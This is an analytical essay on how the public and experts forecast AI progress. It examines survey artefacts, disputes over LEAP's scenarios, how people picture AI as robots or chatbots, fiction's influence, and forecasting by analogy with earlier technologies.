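In everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" can mean "I have no idea". *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) argues that this is why surveys that let people give any probability tend to get so many answers of exactly 50.

When people answer 50 percent because they don't know, they make unlikely events look more likely and likely events look less likely. If 70 people give an event a 10 percent chance and 30 others say 50 percent for this reason, the average is 22 percent.

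Answers like these may have raised the American forecast for 2028, but they can't explain the high forecast for 2068, which they would have pulled down toward 50 percent. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, the median for that year was 88 percent, and a quarter of respondents gave 97 percent or more. Most Americans in 2018 do seem to have thought that human-level machines were likely within fifty years.

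When a survey offers three scenarios, someone with no idea may give each a third. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean toward an even split across whatever options they see. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an 18 percent chance, while economists gave it 14 percent. The public also gave slow progress a slightly higher chance than economists did. Even splitting could explain the first difference, but it fits the second less well. If about a fifth of the public had split their answers evenly and the rest had agreed with the economists, the public's average for rapid progress would have been 18 percent, but its average for slow progress would have been lower than the economists'.

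### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

None of the three scenarios for 2030 in LEAP's first survey described AI staying as it was in 2025. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle many day-long software jobs, write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and plan and book a family vacation.

Bouchard argued that the slow scenario was already close to human-level AI, and that offering it as the lowest option would lead respondents to expect too much. Bouchard noted that the scenario included robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes, while the forecast on the site Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. But the robots in LEAP's scenario needed a consistent environment and occasional human help, so they were less capable than the robot in the Metaculus forecast.

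In a comment on a later post, Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. That estimate now looks far too low for software, because by late 2026 AI models could often finish jobs that take a skilled person a day or more.

One of LEAP's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied on the forum that respondents had been asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that covering every possibility, rather than three scenarios, would have made the survey much longer, that LEAP had other questions for extreme outcomes, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The original report by Murphy and colleagues described slow progress as a plateau close to current levels. So part of the dispute was about what AI could already do in 2025.

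The "best match" reply shows that someone who expected no progress had an option to choose, but it doesn't address Bouchard's worry that the options themselves influenced people. The television study makes that worry plausible. A good test would give half the panel a set of scenarios in which the slowest is no progress. LEAP's author said the institute was testing framing within the panel and would publish more on those tests.

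The second criticism, from Bouchard, was that the institute had reported expected shares of panelists as probabilities. The forum writer titotal worked out why the two can differ.

Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance. If it happens, they expect 90 percent of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, they expect 10 percent to choose "rapid" anyway. On average, they should expect 26 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10). That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalizes squared errors. If the rule penalized the size of the error rather than its square, the best answer would be 10 percent. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

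The institute defended the question itself, saying that researchers can eventually check what share of a panel chose each scenario but can't objectively score a personal opinion about whether progress was rapid. It also argued that the error did not affect the report's main findings. By early December 2025, it had corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

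Later results suggest that the mistake made little difference to the numbers. In February 2026, LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey, which asks for probabilities. The table shows the median answers for the rapid scenario.

| Survey | What it asked for | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, summer 2025 | Share of panelists | 23% | 20% |
| LEAP, February 2026 | Probability | 20% | 20% |
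| Karger and colleagues, October 2025 to February 2026 | Probability | 19% | 10% |

The medians in LEAP hardly changed, perhaps because many people had read the first question as asking for a probability. Or the new wording may have lowered the answers while new AI models raised them.

The choice of experts mattered more. The experts Karger and colleagues surveyed gave rapid progress half the probability that LEAP's experts did. More of them were economists, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the median economist also gave 10 percent in Karger and colleagues' survey and 20 percent in LEAP's. Whether the public thinks rapid progress is more likely than experts do therefore depends partly on which experts you ask.

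### Why the public went from expecting more than experts to expecting less

In 2018, the American public's combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machines by 2026, 35 years earlier than AI researchers' forecast in 2016. In 2025, the public expected less progress than experts did on most of LEAP's questions. This reversal may reflect differences in how the surveys defined human-level AI, how they asked their questions, or who answered them. It may also reflect experts moving their own forecasts earlier.

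The researchers' definition was stricter than the public's, but that explains little of the 2018 gap between their forecasts. In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI researchers forecast when machines would do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That definition is very close to the public's, and the researchers still put the chance at 50 percent by 2060. Walsh's experts and lay readers also disagreed, though they answered the same question.

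The question format doesn't explain the 2018 gap either. The public gave probabilities for fixed years. Researchers forecast later dates when asked this way, so if the format had any effect, it probably made the gap look smaller.

LEAP's questions showed people current values, which may have lowered the public's forecasts in 2025. But experts saw the same values, and the German public also expected less than experts on 50 of 71 developments in a survey that didn't show current values.

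Differences between samples are harder to rule out. Members of LEAP's public panel are unusually diligent, while the 2018 respondents came from an ordinary polling panel. The more and less accurate members of LEAP's panel had similar expectations, but they are all diligent, so this doesn't show whether less diligent people would answer differently.

The group of experts surveyed also changed, from AI researchers to a panel that includes economists and policy specialists. This probably matters little, since only 7.8 percent of comparisons between LEAP's types of expert showed a significant difference, and about 5 percent would by chance. Where researchers come from may matter more. In the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers from Asia expected human-level machines in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Even the Asian researchers' date,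 2046, was 20 years later than the American public's.

Part of the change came from AI researchers, whose forecast moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether the researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 date fits that habit, at 24 years away, but the 2016 date was 45 years away, so habit alone wouldn't have predicted the shift. The date the public gave in 2018 was still 21 years earlier than the researchers' new one. For the public to end up expecting less than experts, people must have become more cautious or answered the new questions more cautiously because of how they were asked.

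The rapid scenario is the closest recent match to the 2018 question, and the public gave it an 18 percent chance by the end of 2030, about five years away. In 2018, the public gave human-level machines a 54 percent chance within ten years, or about 32 percent within five if the chance is the same each year. The drop may reflect both a loss of confidence and differences between the surveys. The rapid scenario also requires AI to write prize-worthy novels and robots to fix plumbing, and its respondents spent hours on the survey.

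The type of question also matters. In LEAP's first survey, the public gave the rapid scenario slightly more weight than experts did, yet expected lower scores on FrontierMath and fewer driverless rides. The public also expected AI to have less impact on society, giving a 43 percent chance that by 2040 it would matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity, while experts gave a 63 percent chance.

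In 2026, LEAP asked the public about AGI, but it used the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter standard of comparison and a different format. Any difference from earlier results could therefore reflect either a real change in public opinion or the change in the questions.

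## Why people picture robots when asked about AI

People need some idea of what AI is before they can forecast what it will do, and most survey questions only partly define it. When researchers have asked people what they imagine, many have answered "a robot", although probably fewer do so now than in 2020.

### How many people picture a robot

In *Scary Robots*, a British survey published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 percent described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, which the researchers counted as a plausible definition. Another 25 percent, or 156 people, mentioned robots. Someone can mention robots as an example without thinking that all AI is robots, so the abstract's statement that this quarter "thought it meant robots" is a little too strong.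 Those 156 people were only about 14 percent of the full sample of 1,078, since many respondents had never heard of AI or gave no description.

Robots came up more often in an American survey from the spring of 2020. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 people to describe AI in one word, and 37 percent answered "robot", "android" or something similar. Another 20 percent named an existing technology such as computers or speech recognition, and 11 percent named a future one, often a fictional machine such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000.

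A one-word limit probably favors "robot", since it leaves no room for a definition. When the same people were asked whether they thought of AI as having a body, only 16 percent said yes, 19 percent said no, and 51 percent said it depended on the context. Many of them may have chosen "robot" as the nearest available word without firmly believing that AI looks like one.

In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, YouGov gave 1,000 Americans a list of ten technologies and asked which came to mind first when they thought of AI. The most common choice was robotic automation systems, at 20 percent, ahead of text-generation tools at 13 percent and customer-support chatbots at 10 percent. People aged 45 and over were most likely to choose robotics, while younger adults were most likely to choose text generation. But "robotic automation" suggests a factory arm at least as much as a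 humanoid.

The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 to name in their own words "the first type" of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, and only 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction. Not all of that 8 percent pictured a humanoid, since *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the category includes people who named *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the AI is a ship's computer.

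| Survey | What people were to give | Robots | Chatbots and text tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues, UK, published 2019 | A description for a friend | 25% | No separate figure |
| Nader and colleagues, US, 2020 | One word | 37% | No separate figure |
| YouGov, US, 2023 | A choice from ten technologies | 20% | 23% (two options combined) |
| Pew Research Center, US, 2026 | The first type of AI that comes to mind | 8% (with science fiction) | 29% |

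The drop from 37 to 8 percent is so large that the difference in question wording probably accounts for some of it. Asking for a "type" of AI invites people to name a product, while asking for one word invites a synonym. But the wording is unlikely to explain all of the change, because existing technologies of every kind made up only 20 percent of the answers in 2020, and chatbots alone made up 29 percent in 2026. Repeating the 2020 question would show how much less often people now think of robots.

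Experience with chatbots is the obvious explanation. Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of American adults use them. Few people have had a comparable experience with a robot. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 89 percent of participants said they had interacted with an AI that seemed socially intelligent. Of those, 97 percent said it was a chatbot and 3 percent a physical robot.

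Researchers were also slow to study AI other than robots. *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models* (2024), a study of how children aged 5 to 12 understand ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, notes that very little earlier work had looked at AI without a body.

### What Americans compare AI to

Someone who knows that AI is software may still think of it as a kind of person. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". The survey ran from May 2023 to August 2024, skipping four months because of technical problems. The researchers used software to group the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 metaphors.

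The most common metaphors for AI were a tool and a brain, at about 10 percent each, followed by a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent), a robot (8 percent) and a computer (7 percent). Other metaphors included a child, a genie, a dog in training and a thief.

Over the period, people became less likely to compare AI to a computer or a search engine, and more likely to compare it to a teacher, a friend, an assistant or a robot. The robot metaphor was becoming more common just as chatbots were spreading. This doesn't contradict the Pew result, because someone who thinks AI simply is a chatbot is unlikely to write "AI is like a chatbot". A question about metaphors will therefore miss that view almost entirely.

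Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like the metaphors were, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" sounds much more natural than "it is a teacher". Human-likeness rose by 34 percent over the period. Warmth, measured by how close the wording was to words for friendliness and trustworthiness, rose by 41 percent, while a similar score for competence fell by 8 percent.

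Americans probably did not come to think AI less capable during a year in which companies kept releasing stronger models. The scores measure the language people use, and "friend" is further from the vocabulary of competence than "computer" is. A person who switches from "computer" to "friend" may think just as highly of AI as before. The shift toward human comparisons is harder to dismiss, because the individual metaphors and the overall score both moved in that direction.

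### Moscovici's two steps

In Moscovici's theory, people first anchor a new thing in a familiar category. They then objectify it, which means giving the abstract idea a concrete form, as Brondi et al. (2021) explain in a study of robots. Someone who puts AI in the category of "machines that act like people" might picture the Terminator.

People can also associate AI with things that are not machines, such as gods. In an experiment by Spatola and Urbanska, participants saw disguised words for gods, artificial beings or natural things, then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a real word. After words for gods or artificial beings, they recognized religious words faster than neutral ones. The researchers conclude that people draw parallels between AI and the divine. The faster recognition shows that the ideas are linked in memory, but few people volunteer the comparison. Only about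 1 percent of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected likened AI to a god.

Moscovici's theory fits all of these findings, because people who compare AI to a robot, a brain, a god or a dog have all anchored it in something familiar. Its weakness is that it would fit any such comparison, so it doesn't predict which familiar thing people will choose. We have to look at what their surroundings offer to explain that choice.

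### How fiction supplies the image

Cave and colleagues say people might confuse AI with robots because the two fields overlap and because films usually give AI a body. Yet only 14 of their 622 respondents mentioned fiction when describing AI. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*.

Longer conversations suggest that people use images from films without naming the films. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom were studying science or engineering. They held half of the interviews in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. Fifty of the students brought up science fiction unprompted, though only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced them, though they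 had not seen it.

The interviews encouraged such references, since they covered AI and robotics together and asked students to imagine a very bad future. Still, they show how an image from a film can spread beyond it. Vicsek and Pinter point out that science fiction also reaches people through stock photos, memes and everyday conversation. A news story about a hiring algorithm, illustrated with a stock photo of a white plastic android, could leave a reader picturing a robot even if the article never mentions one.

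News articles have linked AI to many things other than robots. Nader and colleagues cite an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, in which AI was associated with space weapons in 1986, search engines in 2006 and driverless vehicles in 2016. Readers could have pictured any of these, but in 2020 more than a third of Americans still said "robot" when asked about AI.

Films may be useful mainly because everyone knows them. About a third of the Budapest students described a bad future by naming a film and trusting the interviewer to understand. "Like the Matrix!" was one student's whole answer. A person who answers this way is using the film as shorthand and may not expect anything like it to happen.

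### Fiction or earlier technology

If people's image of the robot comes from films, that is a problem for the hypothesis that they base their forecasts of AI on earlier technologies, because most people have never owned or worked with a humanoid robot. Even the word "robot" comes from a 1920 play, Karel Čapek's *Rossum's Universal Robots*. Household robots are mostly vacuum cleaners, and Pew Research Center found that only 13 percent of American adults say they have one that uses AI.

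The Budapest interviews suggest that people draw on films to imagine a bad future with AI and on things they know to imagine a good one. Students described machine uprisings and dictatorships from films when Vicsek and Pinter asked them for a bad future, but they had few films to draw on for a good one. One student extended the robot vacuum to a home in which everything works automatically and responds to voice commands. Another thought robots could take over the cooking, cleaning and dishes.

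The researchers separately asked students what they thought was likely. Most thought the film-like futures were exaggerated and at best partly possible, typically in 100 to 200 years. They were more inclined to expect modest help from robots in everyday life. So familiar machines influenced these students' expectations more than fiction did, although fiction had more influence on what they could imagine. This gives some support to the hypothesis that earlier technologies shape expectations, but the evidence comes from a small group of educated young people in one city.

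Surveys have also not found a simple effect of fiction on beliefs about AI. Nader and colleagues found that people who got their information about it from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace human jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news.

What people thought of the films mattered more than whether they relied on them. The researchers compared 455 people who considered entertainment media's portrayal of AI realistic with 175 who considered it unrealistic:

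| Belief about AI | Portrayal is realistic | Portrayal is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| It can take over the world | 24% | 19% |

People who found the films realistic were less likely to believe in the two dangers that were already close at hand. We would expect this if dramatic pictures of AI crowd out ordinary ones. The difference on AI taking over the world is much weaker evidence. Nader and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but with these numbers, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The direction of influence is also unclear, since people who already think AI can form relationships or seize power will naturally find films about it more realistic.

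*Optimus Primed*, a study of how people think about robots, found no link between the fictional robots people remembered and their understanding of real ones. But it found that people who felt more sympathy for good robot characters were more willing to work with a real robot and to trust it. Fiction may therefore affect feelings about robots more than beliefs about how they work. However, if nearly everyone has absorbed the same few stories, comparing people who remember more robots with those who remember fewer would miss most of fiction's influence.

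### From the picture to the forecast

Suppose a pollster asks two people whether machines will do most office work by 2036. One pictures a humanoid robot. She has never seen one work in an office, so she says no. The other pictures the chatbot that already drafts his emails, and says yes. They may have read the same news about AI and differ only in which machine they pictured.

A person who pictures a humanoid robot may wait for machines that can walk and do housework, and pay little attention to progress in software. Chatbots can also mislead people, since someone who gets excellent advice from one on fixing a leaking pipe may expect a machine to fix the pipe sooner than robots will be able to.

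Cave and colleagues consider robots a poor guide to AI because many robots are not very intelligent, and AI does not have to act physically. They worry that people who imagine AI with a body will think about killer robots and overlook problems such as biased algorithms. By the same reasoning, these people could also overlook advances in AI that has no body.

No study seems to have measured both how people picture AI and their forecasts for specific dates, so any link between the two is an inference. The nearest studies measured attitudes. Cheng and colleagues found that people's metaphors for AI helped predict whether they trusted it and were willing to use it. *What do we expect from robots?* (Di Battista, 2021) found that people who saw robots as concrete and already part of life accepted them more readily than people who saw them as distant. People who see robots as part of life presumably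 also expect more of them soon, but accepting a technology is different from expecting it.

The Budapest interviews hint at a direct link between picturing robots and what people expect of AI. In 2021–22, students often assumed that AI would not create real art in the foreseeable future, if ever. One described human creativity as something "I don't think a robot will be able to match". Vicsek and Pinter found that this assumption had largely disappeared by 2024–25, when many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. Perhaps the students had stopped picturing AI as a robot, or perhaps seeing software produce pictures would have changed their forecast whatever they had imagined before.

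Earlier surveys count against the idea that picturing robots makes people expect little of AI. In 2018, Americans expected human-level machines much sooner than AI researchers did, and two years later "robot" was still their most common word for AI. If picturing robots made people think AI had to wait for better hardware, they should have expected human-level machines later than the researchers did. Either the picture had little effect on their forecasts, or it made them expect these machines sooner because they pictured the capable robots in films.

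Fictional robots can do almost anything, so people who start from them may expect too much of AI. In January 2024, the FrameWorks Institute asked American focus groups to imagine the country in 2050 if things went as well as possible. One participant said that technology "will do everything for us, like the Jetsons", the cartoon family with a robot maid. According to the institute, when people talked about AI replacing humans a few years earlier, they mostly talked about robots taking over. The institute's request for an optimistic future explains some of the change in tone, but people described all-powerful machines both times.

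Some people also expect machines to have feelings soon. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the median American respondent expected sentient AI within five years. When Dreksler and colleagues asked Americans in 2024 about AI with subjective experience, the median answer was 2050. The answers may differ because the word "sentient" reminds people of films and "subjective experience" does not. It is just as possible that respondents had been talking to chatbots that sounded sentient, or that the surveys differed in some other way.

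Fiction can also lead people to forecast later dates. The Budapest students mostly thought film-like futures were a century or more away, and some became more positive about AI because they found the films too negative. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like the plot of a film. A survey respondent who ticks "never" for "machines beyond human control" may be reacting more to *The Terminator* than to the possibility itself.

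Surveys can also replace respondents' picture of AI by defining the term. After asking people to describe AI, Cave and colleagues told them all that it meant computer systems able to do things like recognize speech, make decisions and translate languages. Even respondents who had just described robots therefore received this definition before being asked how likely various futures were. Of the whole sample, 30 percent thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people, and 16 percent thought it unlikely. Detailed scenarios like LEAP's go further and specify what the software and the robots can each do. The robot picture should therefore matter most in short polls that ask about "AI" without defining it.

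## How comparison with earlier technologies produces a forecast

Someone who pictures AI as a robot or a chatbot might use an analogy to forecast what it will do by 2036. They would think of an earlier technology, work out which parts of its history correspond to AI, and expect AI to repeat the rest. We can't infer their forecast from the picture alone.

### Recalling, matching and carrying over

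The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that people who draw an analogy carry over the relations between things and mostly ignore what the things themselves are like. Her main example compares an atom to the solar system. People who hear it conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

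People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes. Gentner calls this preference systematicity. The sun is hotter and more massive than the planets, but people carry over only the difference in mass, because it helps explain why the planets circle the sun and not the other way round.

People who compare AI to electricity apply only some of what they know about electricity to AI. They may reason that the benefits of electric motors came late because owners first had to redesign their factories, which took decades. Because each step in this history causes the next, people can easily apply the whole sequence to AI, including the decades, without asking whether companies must rebuild anything comparable to use it.

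The encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) divides comparison with an earlier case into three stages. In retrieval, the new case reminds a person of an old one. In mapping, they match up the two cases and draw conclusions about the new one. In evaluation, they check whether those conclusions contradict what they already know about the new case, though a conclusion that passes this check can still be false.

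Analogies often go wrong because people tend to recall cases that look like the new one, whether or not they work the same way. In one study that Gentner describes, participants needed a persuasive analogy for a scenario that had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with only 30 percent when it didn't. Experts in a subject are better at recalling cases that share only the underlying structure.

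If this applies to AI, laypeople and experts should compare it with different technologies. A chat window looks like a search engine, and a humanoid robot looks something like a factory robot, so search engines and factory robots should come to mind easily. Electricity looks nothing like AI, so mostly people who have studied how technologies spread will think of it. No study seems to have tested this with forecasts of AI.

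### The first comparison tends to stick

In *"What Is It?" Categorization Flexibility and Consumers' Responses to Really New Products*, Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001) studied what happens when a new product fits more than one familiar category. They chose the digital camera, which people could classify as either a camera or a computer accessory. None of the 40 students in a preliminary test had seen or used one.

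In the first experiment, 128 undergraduates saw two advertisements for the same digital camera in random order. One described it as working like a camera, and the other as working like a scanner. Students marked on a store plan where they would look for the product, some after the first ad and the rest after both. Finally, everyone picked which of three photographs, from blurry to sharp, showed the picture quality they expected.

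A second experiment, with 83 students, used ads that stated the comparison explicitly. One ad said that people *take* pictures with the product, as they would with a camera, and the other said that they *process* pictures with it, as they would with a scanner. The table shows how many students would have looked for the product among the cameras.

| When students chose a department | Camera ad first | Scanner ad first |
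|---|---|---|
| First experiment, after one ad | 74% | 32% |
| First experiment, after both ads | 59% | 35% |
| Second experiment, after one ad | 66% | 25% |
| Second experiment, after both ads | 57% | 31% |

In the first experiment, the first ad still had more influence than the second after students had seen both. Students who placed the product among the cameras also expected better pictures. Among students who chose a department after one ad, expected picture quality averaged 1.82 for those who chose the camera department and 1.37 for those who chose the computer department, on a scale from 1 to 3.

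The order of the ads probably had only a small effect on expectations. Moreau and colleagues conclude that it changed how well students expected the product to perform, but the tests they report compare students by the department they chose, and some may have already leaned toward one department. Even if the choice of department caused the whole 0.45-point difference, the first ad changed that choice for only 42 percent of students, so it would have moved the average expectation by about 0.19 points.

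Spelling out the comparison helped with what students expected. Those who chose the camera department after one ad and then saw the other expected almost the same picture quality as those who had chosen the computer department (1.55 and 1.50). But students still tended to follow the first ad when choosing a department. The gap after both ads was 26 points, no smaller than in the first experiment. It was not statistically significant, but the second experiment also had fewer students.

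This suggests that telling people "AI is like electricity" is riskier than telling them "AI is like electricity in that almost every industry can use it", because the longer version gives them less reason to assume that AI will also take decades. But the students were judging a product already on sale, and nobody asked them to predict when something would happen. The experiments support the idea that a category shapes expectations, but they don't show how much it shapes a ten-year forecast.

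### One person, three forecasts

Suppose a pollster asks a bookkeeper in December 2026, "What is the chance that AI will do most of the bookkeeping in small firms by the end of 2036?" Her answer could depend heavily on which earlier technology she thinks of first.

If she thinks of factory robots, she may remember the welding arms at a car plant. These robots took over a few repetitive jobs, but they were expensive to buy and set up, and small workshops mostly did without them. She expects small firms to do without AI bookkeepers too, and gives a forecast of 10 percent.

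If she thinks of the internet, she may remember that it spread quickly once people could get online cheaply. One LEAP panelist estimated that the web took 10 or 15 years to change people's lives. If she counts the same number of years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, she would expect AI to change her work between 2032 and 2037. Most of that period will be over by the end of 2036, so she says 80 percent.

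If she has read about electricity, she may know that manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Counting from 2022 again, the same delay would put the change between 2042 and 2062, so she says 5 percent.

| Source technology | What she carries over | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robots | Useful for a few tasks, too expensive for small firms | 10% | 20% |
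| The internet | Cheap to join, changes daily life in 10 to 15 years | 80% | 95% |
| Electricity | Changes everything, but only after decades | 5% | 95% |

The forecasts based on factory robots and electricity are almost the same for 2036, but the comparison with robots implies that AI will never matter much to small firms, while the comparison with electricity implies that it will eventually transform them. To distinguish these views, a survey would need to ask about a later date, such as 2066, as well as the next ten years.

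Her forecast also depends on her starting date. If she counted from 2012 instead, a comparison with electricity would place the change between 2032 and 2052, and she might say 20 percent. A comparison with the internet would place it between 2022 and 2027, which she could check against her own job.

She could also ask which parts of each history apply to AI. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robots are physical objects, while software can be copied. The cost of building each machine is therefore a poor reason to expect AI bookkeepers to spread slowly. Other parts of the robot comparison, such as the need for someone to deal with unusual cases, may apply better.

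Another mistake is to use a delay from one stage of a technology's history to forecast a different stage. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people often jump between four time scales and make badly wrong predictions as a result. The long delay with electricity came after factories had adopted it, so it is weak evidence of when AI will be *able* to keep a firm's books, or when small firms will let it, which is what the pollster asked.

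### Ranking AI against electricity and the wheel

LEAP asks its panelists to compare AI with earlier technologies directly. They give the probability that AI's net impact on society by the end of 2040 will fall into each of six levels of the "technological Richter scale", which Nate Silver introduced in his book *On the Edge*. Murphy and colleagues give these levels and examples:

| Level | Description | Examples |
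|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

A panelist's mean level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities they gave. For instance, someone who gives level 6 a 20 percent chance, level 7 a 40 percent chance, level 8 a 30 percent chance and level 9 a 10 percent chance has a mean level of 7.3. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026:

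| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |

These changes are larger than they look because the scale is logarithmic. Silver borrowed this feature from the earthquake scale, on which each whole step is a tenfold increase, according to a passage from his book quoted in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. If each step on Silver's scale is also tenfold, superforecasters raised the impact they expected by about 145 percent, experts by 58 percent and the public by 17 percent. In 2026 the experts would be expecting about six times as much impact as the public. These figures are only illustrative, because impact on society has no unit and panelists may simply have picked the examples that felt right.

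The averages also do not show that individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15 percent rose by more than one level and 11 percent fell by more than one. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

A person with no opinion could give an answer close to the public's. Splitting the probability evenly among the six levels gives a mean of 7.5 and a 50 percent chance of level 8 or higher, compared with the public's 7.18 and 43 percent in 2025. An even split would also give a 33 percent chance of level 9 or 10, but the public gave only 22 percent, so at least some people must have favored the lower levels.

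The examples omit the computer, the internet and the smartphone, which are among the most obvious comparisons for AI. So two people who both think AI will matter as much as the internet may choose different levels if one ranks the internet with social media and the other ranks it with electricity.

The question supplies the comparisons, so it can't show which ones people would make unprompted. No one can check the answers in 2040, either. Because the question is subjective, the institute decided not to score the answers and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

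### Do people make these comparisons unprompted?

Some of LEAP's participants forecast AI's effects by comparing it with earlier technologies. One question asked how the number of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs would change, without mentioning earlier technologies. According to Murphy and colleagues, one respondent answered by recalling e-commerce. The respondent wrote that a prediction made in 1995 that e-commerce would exceed 5 percent of sales by 2000 would have been far too high, but the same prediction for 2010 would have been too low. The respondent expected AI to change work greatly, though not overnight.

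Another respondent, who expected fewer white-collar jobs, recalled that the Industrial Revolution and the computer had also created new kinds of work. But the respondent said those changes took decades and gave people time to learn new skills, while AI is coming "much much faster". In Gentner's terms, this person matched AI to the earlier technologies, noticed a difference in speed, and did not carry the reassuring part of that history over to AI.

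Participants disagreed in the same way about AI's overall impact. One who expected a smaller impact wrote that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and that computers took about 25. Participants who expected a larger impact often replied that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Participants also drew different conclusions from driverless cars. Some cited more than 15 years of development and over $100 billion of investment as a warning about AI in general, while one argued that technologies tend to improve very quickly once people start using them in the real world.

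Two people can start from the same earlier technology and reach opposite forecasts, because they remember different parts of its history or disagree about whether AI is an exception. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the earlier technology alone determines the forecast.

These examples also come mainly from experts. Murphy and colleagues attribute the reasons they highlight to experts and don't analyze the public's reasons separately. There is much less evidence about laypeople. Neither the Budapest interviews nor the American study of metaphors shows laypeople using how fast an earlier technology spread to predict how fast AI will.

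The Forecasting Research Institute could probably settle this with explanations it has already collected from the public. Researchers could count how many people mention an earlier technology when the question doesn't, record which one they mention, and check whether it predicts their forecast.

### When analogies improve forecasts

Past technologies are evidence for a forecast about AI. There are good records of how long people took to adopt electricity, cars and the internet, and a forecaster who ignored all of them would have little to go on except current trends and other people's opinions.

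In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether using analogies systematically improves forecasts. They asked experts to predict the decisions that people made in eight conflicts. Some experts used only their own judgment. Others listed similar past situations, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator then derived a forecast from these answers.

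Experts who simply gave their judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. The structured forecasts were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though they may have been better forecasters anyway. Working together did not improve the experts' accuracy.

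The comparison was probably between structured and unstructured uses of analogies, since Green and Armstrong note that people often use analogies without any structure when forecasting. Their results therefore support listing and rating several cases more than they support reasoning by analogy in general. A survey respondent who quickly thinks of one technology is more like the experts who got 32 percent right. Predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide is also very different from predicting how fast a technology will develop.

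The main danger of unstructured analogy is relying on a single case that happens to be vivid or to look like AI. If many people did this, they would probably be fairly sure of their own forecasts but disagree with each other, because each would be following a different example. LEAP's results fit this pattern to some extent. Murphy and colleagues divided the variation in forecasts into people's uncertainty about their own answers and disagreement between people. Uncertainty made up 49 percent of the variation among experts, but only 37 percent among the public. This is weak evidence, because overconfidence from any other cause would produce the same pattern.

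### Other reasons for caution

The public expected less progress than experts did on most of LEAP's questions. Slow or disappointing earlier technologies could explain this, but so could inattention, distrust of AI companies, or a sensible view of how often big changes happen within a few years.

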